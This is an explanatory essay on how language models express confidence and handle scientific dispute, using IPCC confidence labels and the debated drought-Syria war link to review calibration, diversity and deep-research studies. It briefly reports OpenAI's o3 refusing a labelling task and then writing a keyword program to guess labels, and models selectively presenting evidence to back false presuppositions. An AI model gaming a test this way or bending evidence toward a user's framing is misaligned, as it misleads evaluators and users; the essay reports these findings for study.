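Without a source text, a model can report how well supported a finding is only if it learned this in training. To test whether it did, researchers need a large set of findings that experts have already rated by strength of support, and the IPCC's reports provide one.

Since 2010, the IPCC has had common rules for describing uncertainty. Katharine Mach, who later led the expert panel on conflict, helped write them. The reports' writers consider the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and how far specialists agree. They then choose one of five levels of confidence: very low, low, medium, high or very high. For example, the IPCC has low confidence in long-term trends in the number of tropical cyclones. On a separate scale for probability, "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%.

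Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023), in *ClimateX*, collected 8,094 sentences with confidence labels from the three main volumes of the latest assessment. They removed the labels from 300 of them and asked three models to supply the missing label, choosing from low, medium, high and very high. (The IPCC's final reports contain almost no findings with very low confidence.)

GPT-4 scored highest, at 47%, after seeing one example of each label. Random guessing would score 25%, and answering "medium" every time would score 33%. Three educated volunteers without climate expertise scored 36%.

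The researchers turned the labels into numbers, from 0 for low to 3 for very high, to see whether the wrong answers were too high or too low. The table gives the average answer for each true label.

| True label | GPT-4 | Cohere's Command-XL | Three volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0) | 1.06 | 1.82 | 1.46 |
| Medium (1) | 1.41 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| High (2) | 1.88 | 2.36 | 1.89 |
| Very high (3) | 1.98 | 2.55 | 1.88 |

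Lacombe and colleagues correctly emphasise that the models overestimated confidence in the findings labelled low and medium. The error was large, with GPT-4 recognising only 5 of the 50 low-confidence findings. But GPT-4 also underestimated confidence in the findings labelled very high, and its average answer over all 300 findings was 1.60, close to the true average of 1.50, so it was not very overconfident overall. It was poor at telling strong findings from weak ones, so its answers clustered in the middle, as the volunteers' did. Only Command-XL was overconfident in general.

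Poor discrimination may be as bad for a reader as overconfidence. Llama 3.3's encyclopedia article on climate security had this fault in its prose, since it used the same mild hedges for every claim.

Progress on this test was slow for the next two years. *LLMs Performance Evaluation* (2025), from Stony Brook University and Brookhaven National Laboratory, tested four later OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The newer models did better, but the best score was only 51%. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth followed up their own study with *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), which found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 49%. A far smaller model they had trained on the other labelled sentences scored 54%.

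The follow-up's title refers to calibration, which is how well the confidence expressed matches the confidence the evidence warrants. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 42% with no reasoning before its answer, 45% with a little, 36% with somewhat more, and 42% with the maximum amount. It also became more overconfident as it began to reason at greater length. Each score is based on 300 sentences and has a margin of error of five or six points, so some of this variation is probably noise, but there is no sign that longer reasoning solved the problem.

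### Knowing the answer or remembering it

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 49% to 89% when it could search the web. Lacombe and colleagues infer that models mainly lack access to the right evidence. But the IPCC publishes these sentences online with the confidence level in brackets at the end, so the model could have looked up the answers. The test cannot distinguish that from weighing the evidence.

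Even without search, a model may remember the labels from its training data. GPT-3.5's training data included text from the time of the IPCC's volume on physical science, but ended before the volumes on cutting emissions and on impacts, which includes the findings on war. In the 2023 test, GPT-3.5 was about twice as good at telling the labels apart for the physical science volume as for the other two. That looks like recall, although physical science may also be easier to judge.

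The wording of a sentence can also reveal its label. OpenAI's o3 at first refused to label all 300 sentences, then wrote a short program that searched for words such as "suggest" and "unlikely". The program scored 41%, better than the volunteers, although it contained no information about the climate.

*Can Reasoning LLMs Synthesize Complex Climate Statements?* (Lu, 2025) used a better test. Models read each IPCC conclusion along with the IPCC's discussion of the evidence, then had to supply the missing label. In a control condition, they saw only the conclusion and its source.

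| Model | With the evidence | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66% | 57% |
| o3-mini | 65% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 41% |

All three models did better with the evidence, so they were not relying on memory alone. But about 55% of the conclusions were labeled "high", so a model that always answered "high" would have scored nearly as well as DeepSeek-R1 did without the evidence. The evidence was also easier to use than a set of journal articles, because the IPCC had already selected and interpreted it.

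In other fields, models may judge evidence too strictly as well as too leniently. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared how models and specialists assessed papers on microbes and cancer. When they disagreed about the strength of the evidence, Gemini 2.5 models tended to rate it slightly higher than the specialists did, and GPT-5 slightly lower.

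A model that can choose the right label may still not mention uncertainty in an ordinary answer. In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024), trained raters scored short answers to 300 questions about climate change. In one experiment, GPT-4 averaged 4.4 for correct language but only 2.7 for handling uncertainty. Describing the scoring criteria in the prompt raised the uncertainty score to 2.9. The answers date from 2023 and were limited to three or four sentences, which leaves little room for caveats, but many people ask for answers of about that length.

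### Exaggerated impacts

A model can also misreport the size of an effect. *Climate in the Machine*, a 2025 doctoral thesis at City University of Hong Kong, compared the answers of GPT models with expert ratings in the IPCC's 2023 Synthesis Report. The models systematically overstated the impacts of climate change, even more so when the prompt told them to act as a climate scientist.

Telling a model to act as an expert made its answers worse here, although this is commonly recommended as a way to improve them. The ClimateX prompt described the model as a knowledgeable climate science assistant, so some of the overconfidence on that test may have come from the prompt. The thesis's baseline model did not overstate impacts, so not every model had this problem.

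The thesis concerns climate impacts in general. If the same tendency extends to war, a model would describe the IPCC's "small" effect on conflict as large, especially when asked to answer as a climate scientist. Asking it to answer as a political scientist who studies civil war might work better, but nobody seems to have tested that.

### Low confidence is not the same as disagreement

Even a perfect score on ClimateX would not show that a model can report a dispute. The IPCC's confidence level combines evidence and agreement, so a finding with few studies that specialists interpret in the same way can have the same label as one with dozens of studies from which they draw opposite conclusions. The IPCC sometimes rates evidence and agreement separately. For example, it gives the rating "limited evidence, high agreement" to the finding that past projections of warming broadly match later observations.

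Research on climate and conflict includes both shared uncertainty and disagreement. Members of the 2019 panel largely agreed that they had low confidence in the proposed mechanisms, while Hsiang's and Buhaug's teams drew different conclusions from many of the same studies. If a model's summary used "low confidence" for both cases, readers would know not to rely on the findings, but they couldn't tell whether researchers need more data or disagree about the data they have.

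## Why might a model favour the most familiar account?

If a model attributes the war in Syria to drought, that account may have appeared in its training text more often than any other. Post-training may have rewarded the model for giving one clear answer. The user's question may have assumed that drought was the cause. Or the model may have learned to associate the war with drought so strongly that it misinterpreted evidence against that account. These explanations predict different errors, and researchers have tested all of them on other subjects, but apparently not on climate and conflict.

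### How often the training text repeats a claim

Most companies keep their training text secret, but the developers of two open models, OLMo and BLOOM, published theirs. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models*, counted how often causal claims appeared in the published text, then asked the models about those claims. "Smoking causes lung cancer" appeared 13,652 times in OLMo's text, and "lung cancer causes smoking" appeared 99 times. The models were generally more accurate about claims that appeared more often. They also tended to affirm a true claim less often when its reverse was relatively common.

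These correlations don't prove that repetition improves accuracy, because common claims may also be easier to judge. So the researchers invented 100 causal relations between made-up words such as "blaonge" and "goloneke", inserted each into ordinary documents up to 1,000 times, and trained OLMo further on those documents. Accuracy rose with the number of repetitions. When they kept the repetitions of a claim at 1,000 and added more denials of it, OLMo's confidence in the claim fell.

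For Syria, this predicts that a model's answer will depend on how often the drought story appears in its training text and how often denials of it appear. The rebuttals by Jan Selby and others should therefore have some effect. A model might even be more confident about a war that few scholars have examined, because nobody has written a rebuttal. But the denials in the experiment took the blunt form "X does not cause Y", while scholars write that they found no clear and reliable evidence. Nobody knows whether a careful denial has as much effect, especially when the same article also repeats the claim several times.

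Details in the question can lead a model away from an often-repeated answer. GPT-4o agreed with 87% of one set of true everyday causal relations when it had no further information. It agreed with 96% when the question described a situation that made the relation more likely, and with 35% when the situation made it less likely. For "rain causes flooding", a situation that makes the relation less likely might be light rain in a city with good drains. Similarly, a user who mentions that a country has a strong government and plenty of irrigation might get a different answer about drought and war.

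The evidence for this mechanism is good for short, simple claims and weak for anything else. The two models with public training text were both small, and Feng and colleagues calculated their correlations from averages over groups of claims, which show less scatter than individual claims would. They also warn that their examples, mostly commonsense ones, may not represent more complex causal questions.

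### Rewarding one clear answer

Developers often post-train a model to earn high scores for its answers while staying close to the model they started with. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the standard formula for the ideal result of this training. For two possible answers, A and B, it implies that

new odds of A over B = old odds × exp(β × (score of A − score of B))

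where a larger β lets the model move further from its starting point. Suppose that a model is equally likely to name one cause of a war or to describe the dispute, and that these answers score 0.6 and 0.5. If β is 10, the new odds are 2.7 to 1, so the model names one cause 73% of the time. If β is 50, the odds are 148 to 1, and it does so 99% of the time. A slight preference among the people who rate answers can therefore almost eliminate the alternative.

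Some evidence suggests that scoring favours confident and familiar answers. Developers often use a reward model, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer, in place of human raters. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models gave higher scores to wrong answers stated directly than to wrong answers stated with doubt. Their accuracy at picking the correct answer fell by an average of 22.6% when that answer expressed uncertainty. Human raters may have a related bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes research in which raters favoured answers that already had a high probability under the original model, even over equally correct ones. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes this "typicality bias" as a partial cause of the narrowing that post-training produces.

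Dierking and colleagues trained three models to prefer one side's answers to multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. One answer to each question reflected, for example, individualism and the other collectivism. The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including those on topics absent from the training. With more training, they also got worse at giving the other side's answer when told to. In most of these failures, the models could no longer recognise which answer belonged to the other side, and only a small share looked like refusals. Extra training on recognition alone restored much of the lost ability and left the models' default answers mostly unchanged.

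If the same happens with scientific questions, a model could lose the ability to state Selby's case, as well as the habit of mentioning it. That is far from certain, because the questions were about values and the researchers deliberately made the training one-sided, whereas real post-training combines many aims.

A model may also be able to describe alternative accounts that hardly ever appear in its answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when models should have chosen evenly among several options, more than 94% of their answers were the same option, although models can describe the distribution they are supposed to produce. Someone who asked a model about Syria fifty times might get the same account each time, even if the model could list competing accounts.

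The best evidence on which stage of training reduces variety comes from Olmo 3, a successor to OLMo whose developers released a copy of the model from each stage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, generated 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Two versions of the finished model kept only 38% and 34% of the variety in meaning that the model had before post-training, although their wording stayed varied.

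The training examples seem to matter as much as the method. The Think version, which learned from examples written by two other models, lost 62% of its variety at that stage, while the Instruct version, which learned from a wider range of examples, lost 38%. On a set of contested questions about values, Think ended up with 78% less variety than the original model. Its answers still often contradicted one another, though, and the researchers could not tell whether the contradictions reflected several viewpoints or mere confusion.

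Some of this loss of variety is welcome, because a model that makes fewer mistakes will also give less varied answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared correct answers alone, only 38% of the narrowing remained on one set of programming problems, but 83% remained on a test of following instructions. Narrowing also isn't inevitable, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models give answers that are more varied than they should be.

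For climate and conflict, this mechanism predicts that a model will keep giving the same account and will tend to leave out doubts, but it doesn't predict which account. Raters might prefer a vivid story about drought or a safe list of five causes. Either could become the default answer, and both would omit the dispute.

### Counting the claims that models make

If post-training narrows models' answers, those answers should contain fewer distinct claims about the world. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the variety of such claims in a set of answers, which they call epistemic diversity. They put 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics to 27 models, which produced 1.7 million answers. The topics included "war" and "the impact of climate change", but not the link between the two.

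Another model, Llama 3.1, broke each answer into separate claims, about 70 million in all. A program then grouped two claims together if each implied the other. This is stricter than the usual test, which measures how similar two sentences look. On that test, a sentence calling Claude Shannon the father of information theory and a sentence denying it score 0.94, where 1 means identical. The usual test could therefore merge "drought caused the war" with its denial, which would make a count of claims about Syria useless.

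The researchers then computed a measure from ecology, where it describes the diversity of species:

diversity = exp(−sum of p × ln p)

Here p is the share of all claims in each group. If a model makes four different claims about a war equally often, the diversity is 4. If it makes one of them 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, the diversity falls to about 2.6, because the rarer claims add little. Before comparing models, the researchers trimmed the samples to cover about the same proportion of what each model would say. Otherwise, a model with many rare claims would look less varied than it is.

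They compared the models with the top 40 pages of a Google search for each topic. The table gives their estimates of average diversity.

| Source of claims | Effective number of distinct claims |
|---|---|
| Models answering from memory | 940 |
| The same models with retrieved web pages | 1,596 |
| Web search | 3,111 |

Even GPT-5, the most diverse model, averaged 2,621, so web search was at least 18.7% more diverse than any model. Larger models were less diverse. Compared with medium-sized models, small ones made the equivalent of 219 more distinct claims and large ones 186 fewer. Still, diversity has generally risen since late 2022 in every model family except Qwen. Gemma 3 and GPT-5 showed the biggest gains over their predecessors.

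This rise is compatible with the research on post-training. Karouzos and colleagues compared one model before and after post-training, while Wright and colleagues compared finished models released in different years. Post-training could narrow the range of every model's answers even as newer models start from a broader base or include more detail in each answer. But the rise counts against the idea that models are steadily converging on fewer claims.

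The measure has two limitations that matter for a disputed subject. First, it counts false claims as well as true ones, so smaller models may score higher partly because they make more mistakes. Wright and colleagues suggest instead that larger models memorise more, and note that diversity should be considered alongside accuracy. Second, the measure pools the answers to 200 requests, whereas most people read one answer. A model that gave every reader the same fair summary of the dispute over Syria would therefore score lower than one that blamed only drought in one answer, only sectarianism in the next and only foreign interference in a third.

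The study also found that, for five of eight countries, the models' claims about national figures and events reflected English Wikipedia significantly more than Wikipedia in the local language. The reverse was not true for any country. All the questions were in English. If the pattern extends to war, the familiar account may be the one English speakers know, which may differ from what people in the country say about the war.

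In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) define epistemic diversity differently, by how many of a question's valid answers a model gives. This avoids the problem of counting errors. When they asked leading models 100 times to write about a famous physicist, the models named only about 6% of the people on Wikipedia's list, most often Einstein. When they asked ten times for a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, the models gave only Euclid's, although mathematicians know at least 200.

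They also distinguish *accessible* diversity, which appears in ordinary answers, from *latent* diversity, which appears when someone keeps asking for new answers and rules out the old ones. In ten ordinary answers to a question about a profession, models named between 1.9 and 4 different people on average. Every model gave more valid names when asked for alternatives, but some also named people who did not qualify. For one older model, Qwen 2.5, 71% of the names were invalid.

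If a model can explain the doubts about Syria when asked for them, rewording the question is enough to get them into its answer; otherwise, the model needs sources or different training. Kirsten and colleagues accept that a standard answer is often appropriate, and an essay about Einstein is a good response to a request for a famous physicist. But an explanation of a war that gives only the drought is a bad answer, because one answer should include the other causes too.

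### Questions that assume their answer

People often ask questions that take a cause for granted. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested models on about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, with questions at five levels of presupposition. These invented questions about Syria show the levels:

| Level | Question |
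|---|---|
| Neutral | Did drought cause the war in Syria? |
| Mild | I have a feeling drought caused the war in Syria. Is that right? |
| Unequivocal | What evidence shows that drought caused the war in Syria? |
| Writing request | Write an article about how drought caused the war in Syria. |
| Writing demand | Write a report proving that drought caused the war in Syria, and cite studies. |

Models agreed more often with both true and false claims as the presupposition grew stronger. Models that reasoned before answering were somewhat more accurate overall, but still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false claims, and 37% to 70% when the presupposition was strongest. The researchers read 240 answers in which two open models had supported a false claim. In 43% of these answers, the model's reasoning showed it presenting evidence selectively or misrepresenting facts.

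Some of the claims were labelled "mixed", which is the closest this test comes to a disputed literature. A neutral answer to these claims counted as correct, but no model gave one much more than a quarter of the time. With reasoning on, GPT-5 Mini did best, with neutral answers 17.5% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave them 3.9% of the time. Reasoning made four of the six models less likely to be neutral. These averages include requests to write an article supporting the claim, and a model that complies isn't necessarily misjudging the evidence. The results are also a year old. Still, they suggest that framing sensitivity (how far a model's answer changes when a question presupposes a different conclusion) may be high for disputed claims.

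A question can also presuppose a link, without giving any evidence for it, by asking how one thing led to another. *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* (Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 276 pairs of causes and effects from arguments about climate change on Reddit and X. The models were told to "unfold all possible causal chains" between each cause and its effect. One chain from climate change to species extinction, for example, ran through earlier seasons, mismatched breeding cycles and falling populations.

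The models produced more than 16,000 chains. When the researchers later asked each model whether each step in its chains caused the next, it usually answered yes. But when they swapped cause and effect, the models still answered yes about half the time. Changing "Does X cause Y?" to "Is Y caused by X?" also changed some answers. The answers to the two wordings differed by 9% to 24% for the original pairs, depending on the model and the measure, and by 25% to 51% for the reversed pairs.

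Allein and colleagues conclude that the models judge causes mainly by associations between words, not by genuine causal reasoning. The effect of rewording supports this, because the two questions mean the same thing. The answers to the swapped questions are weaker evidence because, as the researchers point out, causes in the climate often run both ways. For example, melting ice causes warming, which melts more ice. Most of the nine models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not apply to current ones.

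The human ratings of the chains were favourable but not very informative. Ten students rated 36 chains by OpenAI's o1, the best of the nine models. By majority vote, they judged that 27 had only valid links and 24 were logically coherent. But the students agreed with one another barely more than they would have by chance.

For war, the study predicts that a model asked how drought led to the fighting in Syria will supply the whole chain of failed crops, migration and unrest, and will confirm each link if asked. The study's prompt did not let the models reply that no chain exists, and many real questions don't offer that option either. A coherent chain is also weak evidence that events happened that way, since the disputed account of Syria is coherent too. A model might write an equally fluent chain from drought to peace, in which neighbours learn to share their wells, and a reader could not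 then use fluency to decide which chain to believe.

### When expectations override the evidence

Giving a model the relevant studies should reduce its dependence on memory, but it still has to interpret them. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (Zeevi, Jensen and Strome, 2026) tests this with a logic puzzle disguised as biology. In the puzzle, several laboratories have repeated some of one another's experiments, but a copying accident may have reversed all the results in a laboratory's records, turning every increase into a decrease. If two laboratories report the same direction for the same experiment, either both sets of records are reversed or neither is, and if they report opposite directions, exactly one set is reversed.

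Suppose laboratory A agrees with B, and B agrees with C, but A disagrees with C. No combination of reversed records fits all three facts, so the solver has to find the one that fits the most facts. The real puzzles had 12 laboratories and 24 constraints. One solution satisfied 23 constraints, a runner-up satisfied 22, and the rest satisfied fewer.

The researchers gave models the constraints directly, then gave them the same constraints written as scientific reports. In one set of reports, the second-best solution fitted expected biology better than the best solution did. In another, they removed this advantage by reversing both laboratories' results for selected experiments, which left the logic unchanged. They also added instructions to the first set of reports. The table shows how often two models found the best solution in 48 puzzles.

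| What the model received | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints stated directly | 90% | 96% |
| Reports in which expected biology favours the runner-up | 65% | 27% |
| Reports without that advantage | 77% | 79% |
| Reports favouring the runner-up, plus a request to restate the problem formally | 88% | 44% |
| The same, plus a sentence saying that two laboratories ran each experiment | 85% | 92% |

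Claude Opus 5 could clearly solve the puzzle, but when biology pointed to the second-best solution, it chose that solution 71% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 never found the best solution in those cases. GPT-5.6 Sol's results differed much less between the two sets of reports, and the difference could be due to chance.

A sensible biologist might also choose the runner-up, which satisfied only one constraint fewer and agreed with expected biology in at least 15 more reports. Zeevi and colleagues do not claim that following the constraints is always better science. But one sentence about the design of the experiments raised Claude's score from 44% to 92%. This suggests that Claude had often failed to compare the matching reports, rather than comparing them and deciding to trust the biology. The researchers saw only the final answers, so they can't confirm this. The expected biology also came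 from a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which helped to write the reports.

Research on climate and conflict requires the same kind of comparison. A study that links drought to riots in India does not contradict one that finds no link between drought and civil war in Africa, because they measure different things. Burke's and Buhaug's teams often did contradict each other, because they analysed many of the same wars. A model that doesn't work out which results are comparable may fall back on the most familiar account. If the experiment's result holds here, a model could read a mixed set of studies and still report that drought causes war, and telling it which studies measured the same thing would help. A research agent that never opens the studies it cites fails in a different way.

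One could test this by asking a model to summarise invented studies in which wet years bring more violence than dry ones. Some real studies of Africa have found something similar, so the result would be believable. If the model reported that drought brings violence, it would have followed the familiar account instead of the evidence it was given.

### When the familiar account is the right one

A tendency towards mainstream answers can also be an advantage. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather calls language models "consensus machines" (Hausfather (2025), in *Consensus machines*). Training makes common, consistent answers more probable, and post-training tends to reduce many plausible replies to one. Hausfather thinks this is mostly good for subjects such as climate change, vaccines and evolution, on which the American public disagrees much more than scientists do. Someone who searches Google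 for reasons to doubt global warming will soon find them, while a model usually has to be pushed to provide them. Even Grok, whose developers have tried to steer it towards their own views, mostly gives accurate answers about climate science.

Hausfather worries most that people will choose models trained to reinforce what they already believe. The hope is that models will instead restore some of the common ground that existed when most people watched the same evening news.

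This is a good argument where the science is settled. A reader who asks whether humans are warming the planet loses nothing of value if the model leaves out the few who deny it. Parts of the research on conflict are nearly as settled. The IPCC has high confidence that climate influences conflict less than socioeconomic factors do, and a model would be right to include this point every time.

Researchers disagree about how much climate affects conflict, and about whether drought contributed to the war in Syria. A model can still have a usual answer to these questions, because some answer will always be the most probable. As Hausfather explains, a model's consensus "isn't a vote of experts" and reflects what its training makes likely. The most common account of human-caused warming matches the experts' account, but politicians and journalists have repeated a much simpler story about Syria than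 specialists tell. A model may therefore repeat the simpler story.

### Are models too green?

Models might also exaggerate the link between climate and war because they express too much concern for the environment. In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) gave 31 models 17 questions from a survey of 2,552 German adults. The questions covered feelings about environmental problems and beliefs about how to deal with them. Nineteen models scored higher than the average German on both, and only four scored lower on both. But 22 were within one standard deviation of the average, so most models expressed no more concern than many Germans do.

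None of the questions concerned war. The closest asked whether people greatly exaggerate the consequences of climate change. A model could firmly answer no and still report that the evidence on conflict is weak, just as Selby takes climate change seriously but rejects the claim about Syria. To show that green attitudes distort answers about war, researchers would need to measure both in the same models and find that the greenest models overstate the link between climate and conflict most, and nobody appears to have done this.

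The models' attitudes also shifted with the user's. When the researchers began with a statement such as "I am a CFO", all three models they tested this way moved away from their usual answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 the most and GPT-5.2 the least. Two people who ask the same neutral question about drought and war could therefore get different answers if one has mentioned working for an environmental charity.

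## Does searching the literature make answers more representative?

Wright and colleagues found that giving models retrieved web pages raised the variety of their claims by about 70%, but the answers still had only half the variety of ordinary search results. Searching helps, but how much depends on which documents the model finds and reads. This matters most for deep research agents, because people use them when they want a thorough answer.

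### How a search can lose one side

A deep research agent writes a query, chooses some of the results, reads them, and uses them to write the next query. It stops when it has enough material or reaches a limit, then writes its report. Suppose someone asks an agent how drought leads to civil war. The search described here is invented, but the documents are real.

If the agent first searches for "how drought causes civil war", it might well find Inside Climate News' *Some Climate Shocks Can Increase the Likelihood of War*, which reports on a study linking conflict to climate extremes, especially where drought passes a critical threshold. It might miss *Drought impacts on armed conflict primarily explained by pre-existing conflict risk* (Michelini, 2025), which emphasizes the risk that existed before the drought. The wording of the query could therefore make one side harder to find before the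 agent has weighed any evidence.

People make the same mistake. In an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, people learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and try to discover it by proposing other triples. Someone who guesses "even numbers rising by two" tends to test triples that fit the guess, such as 8, 10, 12, and never learns that any rising numbers would fit the rule. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) studies this bias in choosing what to test in language models, and distinguishes it from bias in judging evidence the model is given.

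Next, the agent chooses which results to open, usually based on a title and a line or two of text. The choice tends to favour certain websites. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines and measured how unevenly they spread their citations. The result was 0.68 on a scale where 0 means that every site is cited equally often and 1 means that a single site gets all the citations.

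The agent then takes words for its next query from each document it reads. After the article on drought thresholds, it might search for "drought threshold conflict Africa" and move further from Michelini's paper. It can also find one part of an argument and miss the rest. In 2018, Adams and co-authors argued that biased sampling exaggerates the link between climate and conflict, Levy disputed this, and Ide, Barnett and colleagues (2018) answered in *Reply to ‘Sampling bias does not exaggerate climate–conflict claims’*. An agent that finds only one of the three will probably report the point as settled.

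Finally, the agent has to decide when to stop searching. It may stop too soon after finding six documents that agree, when they agree partly because it used similar search terms to find them. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) warns that search agents that are good at finding a single correct answer may be poor at research, which requires opposing viewpoints. Even an agent that has read both sides can leave one out of its report.

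Xiao and Yu (2026) found in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* that different models fail at different steps. They wrote small collections of documents about invented people and events, and asked the models questions such as who wrote a certain book. In some runs the user added a wrong guess and asked the model to check it.

| Model | Effect of the wrong guess | Loss of accuracy |
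|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol | Found contrary documents much less often | 42 to 44 points |
| Qwen3-Next | Found somewhat fewer, and opened far fewer | 34 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 | Usually opened contrary documents, but gave more wrong answers anyway | 15 to 22 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 | No detectable effect | None detected |

The search tool matched keywords, so a model that copied the user's guess into its query got back documents that mentioned it. Models may therefore have missed some contrary documents because they repeated the user's words, rather than because they favored the user's view. Either way, someone who asks about drought gets back pages about drought.

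Putting a search result that supported the wrong answer above one that supported the right answer also made nine of the ten models choose the wrong answer more often, by 8 to 66 percentage points. When the models received all the evidence in full, without having to search, the order had a detectable effect on only one of the ten.

Telling the models to look for evidence against their leading hypothesis had mixed results. Qwen3-Next and MiniMax M2.5 both opened more contrary documents, but Qwen3-Next became 23 points more accurate and MiniMax M2.5 became 10.5 points less accurate. The documents were about 18 words long and the questions had one right answer, so these results are weak evidence about searching a real literature, but they suggest that no single instruction will fix every model.

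### Cautious answers that take one side

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the best-known audit of deep research products on disputed questions, is more than a year old. It used 168 debate questions from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of contentious issues. The questions were leading, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?"

A language model split each answer into statements and sorted them by whether they agreed with the slant of the question, disagreed with it, or were neutral. An answer counted as one-sided unless it had at least one statement that agreed and one that disagreed. Another prompt was used to score how confident the answer sounded, from 1 to 5, and these scores correlated fairly well (0.72) with those of human annotators. An answer counted as overconfident if it was one-sided and scored 5.

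| Deep research mode, August 2025 | One-sided | Overconfident | Accurate citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 15.2% | 79% |
| YouChat | 63.1% | 19.6% | 72% |
| Perplexity | 63.1% | 5.6% | 58% |
| Gemini | 80.1% | 11.2% | 40% or 50% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% | 62% |

(The paper gives two figures for Gemini's citations.)

An answer passes if it contains a single contrary statement, which favours long reports. GPT-5's deep research answers averaged roughly 124 relevant statements, and Gemini's about three. Yet more than half of GPT-5's answers to the debate questions contained no statement on the other side. *Super Research* (2026) proposes a graded score for how a report weighs competing arguments, which could distinguish reports that include a token objection from those that treat both sides fairly.

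The definition is also harsh in that it counts an answer made up entirely of neutral statements as one-sided. This may partly explain why Copilot had both the highest rate of one-sided answers and no overconfident ones.

The leading questions probably raised the rates too. Someone who asks why we should ban bottled water may only want the reasons for a ban. GPT-5 gave those reasons, and it gave the opposite case when the researchers asked why we should *not* ban bottled water. The audit therefore partly measures how sensitive answers are to a question's framing. It included no neutral versions of the questions, so we can't tell from it how one-sided the answers to "Did drought contribute to the war in Syria?" would be.

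Narayanan Venkit and colleagues conclude that deep research reduces overconfidence. That seems right for Perplexity, whose ordinary search mode gave one-sided answers to more than 83% of the debate questions and sounded very confident in more than 90% of its answers. It is doubtful for GPT-5, which gave overconfident answers 16.4% of the time with ordinary web search and 15.2% of the time with deep research. Because its deep research answers were less often one-sided, the share of one-sided answers that sounded fully confident rose slightly, from 24% to 28%.

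It may seem odd that an answer can be cautious and one-sided at once. Here is an invented example:

> Some studies suggest that drought may contribute to civil war, possibly by reducing farm incomes, although the size of the effect remains uncertain.

Every part of this sentence is hedged, but a reader would not learn from it that Buhaug and others dispute the link. A report's balance depends on which claims the agent includes, not on how cautiously it words them. Researchers hedge their own findings out of habit, so an agent that follows the wording of its sources will sound careful even if they all take the same side. The careful tone may make missing views harder to notice.

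Searching doesn't always make answers more cautious, either. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran 11,000 real search queries through several systems. Compared with GPT-4o-mini without web search, GPT-4o-mini with search used 40% fewer tentative words, such as "maybe", and Google's AI summaries used 60% fewer. But words expressing certainty also became rarer, by roughly 30% and 50% respectively.

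### Comparing what an agent read with what it could have read

An audit of finished answers cannot show whether an agent missed the contrary documents or whether there were hardly any to find. To separate these, an evaluator needs to know what was available. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, fix a candidate pool in advance, meaning the set of documents that the search could have drawn on. Each document gets a score from −1, if it opposes a claim, to 1, if it supports it. They then compare two averages:

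pool average = sum of the scores of all documents ÷ number of documents in the pool

read average = sum of the scores of the documents read ÷ number of documents read

They also measure sensitivity to document order, which is how much an estimate changes when the search tool lists the supporting documents before the opposing ones instead of after them.

Suppose the claim is that drought raises the risk of civil war, and the pool has ten documents:

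| A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.8 |

The scores add up to 1.0, so the pool average is 0.1, or very slightly in favour. An agent that reads only four documents could get a very different impression. If the supporting documents come first and it reads A, B, C and D, the read average is 2.8 ÷ 4 = 0.7. If the opposing documents come first and it reads J, I, H and G, the read average is −2.0 ÷ 4 = −0.5. The sensitivity to order is the difference between these averages, 1.2 out of a possible 2. The agent's report could be free of false statements and inaccurate citations in both cases.

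Order had a less extreme effect in real searches. Xiao and colleagues took 200 questions from a collection of medical systematic reviews, with about 16 studies per question, and had two open models each read the studies four times. The average sensitivity to order was 0.24. On 36 debate topics, where most documents clearly take a side, it was 0.58 after two documents. For those topics, they used the public agent Open Deep Research and replaced its web search with a fixed collection. They ran searches in pairs that started with the same query but received the documents in opposite orders. By the fourth round, the queries differed in 64% of the pairs.

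### Correcting for the agent's choices

Xiao and colleagues also try to estimate the pool average from the few documents an agent read. They give more weight to documents the agent was unlikely to choose, because each represents similar documents that the agent never opened. Pollsters do something similar when young people seldom answer the phone, giving more weight to the young people who do.

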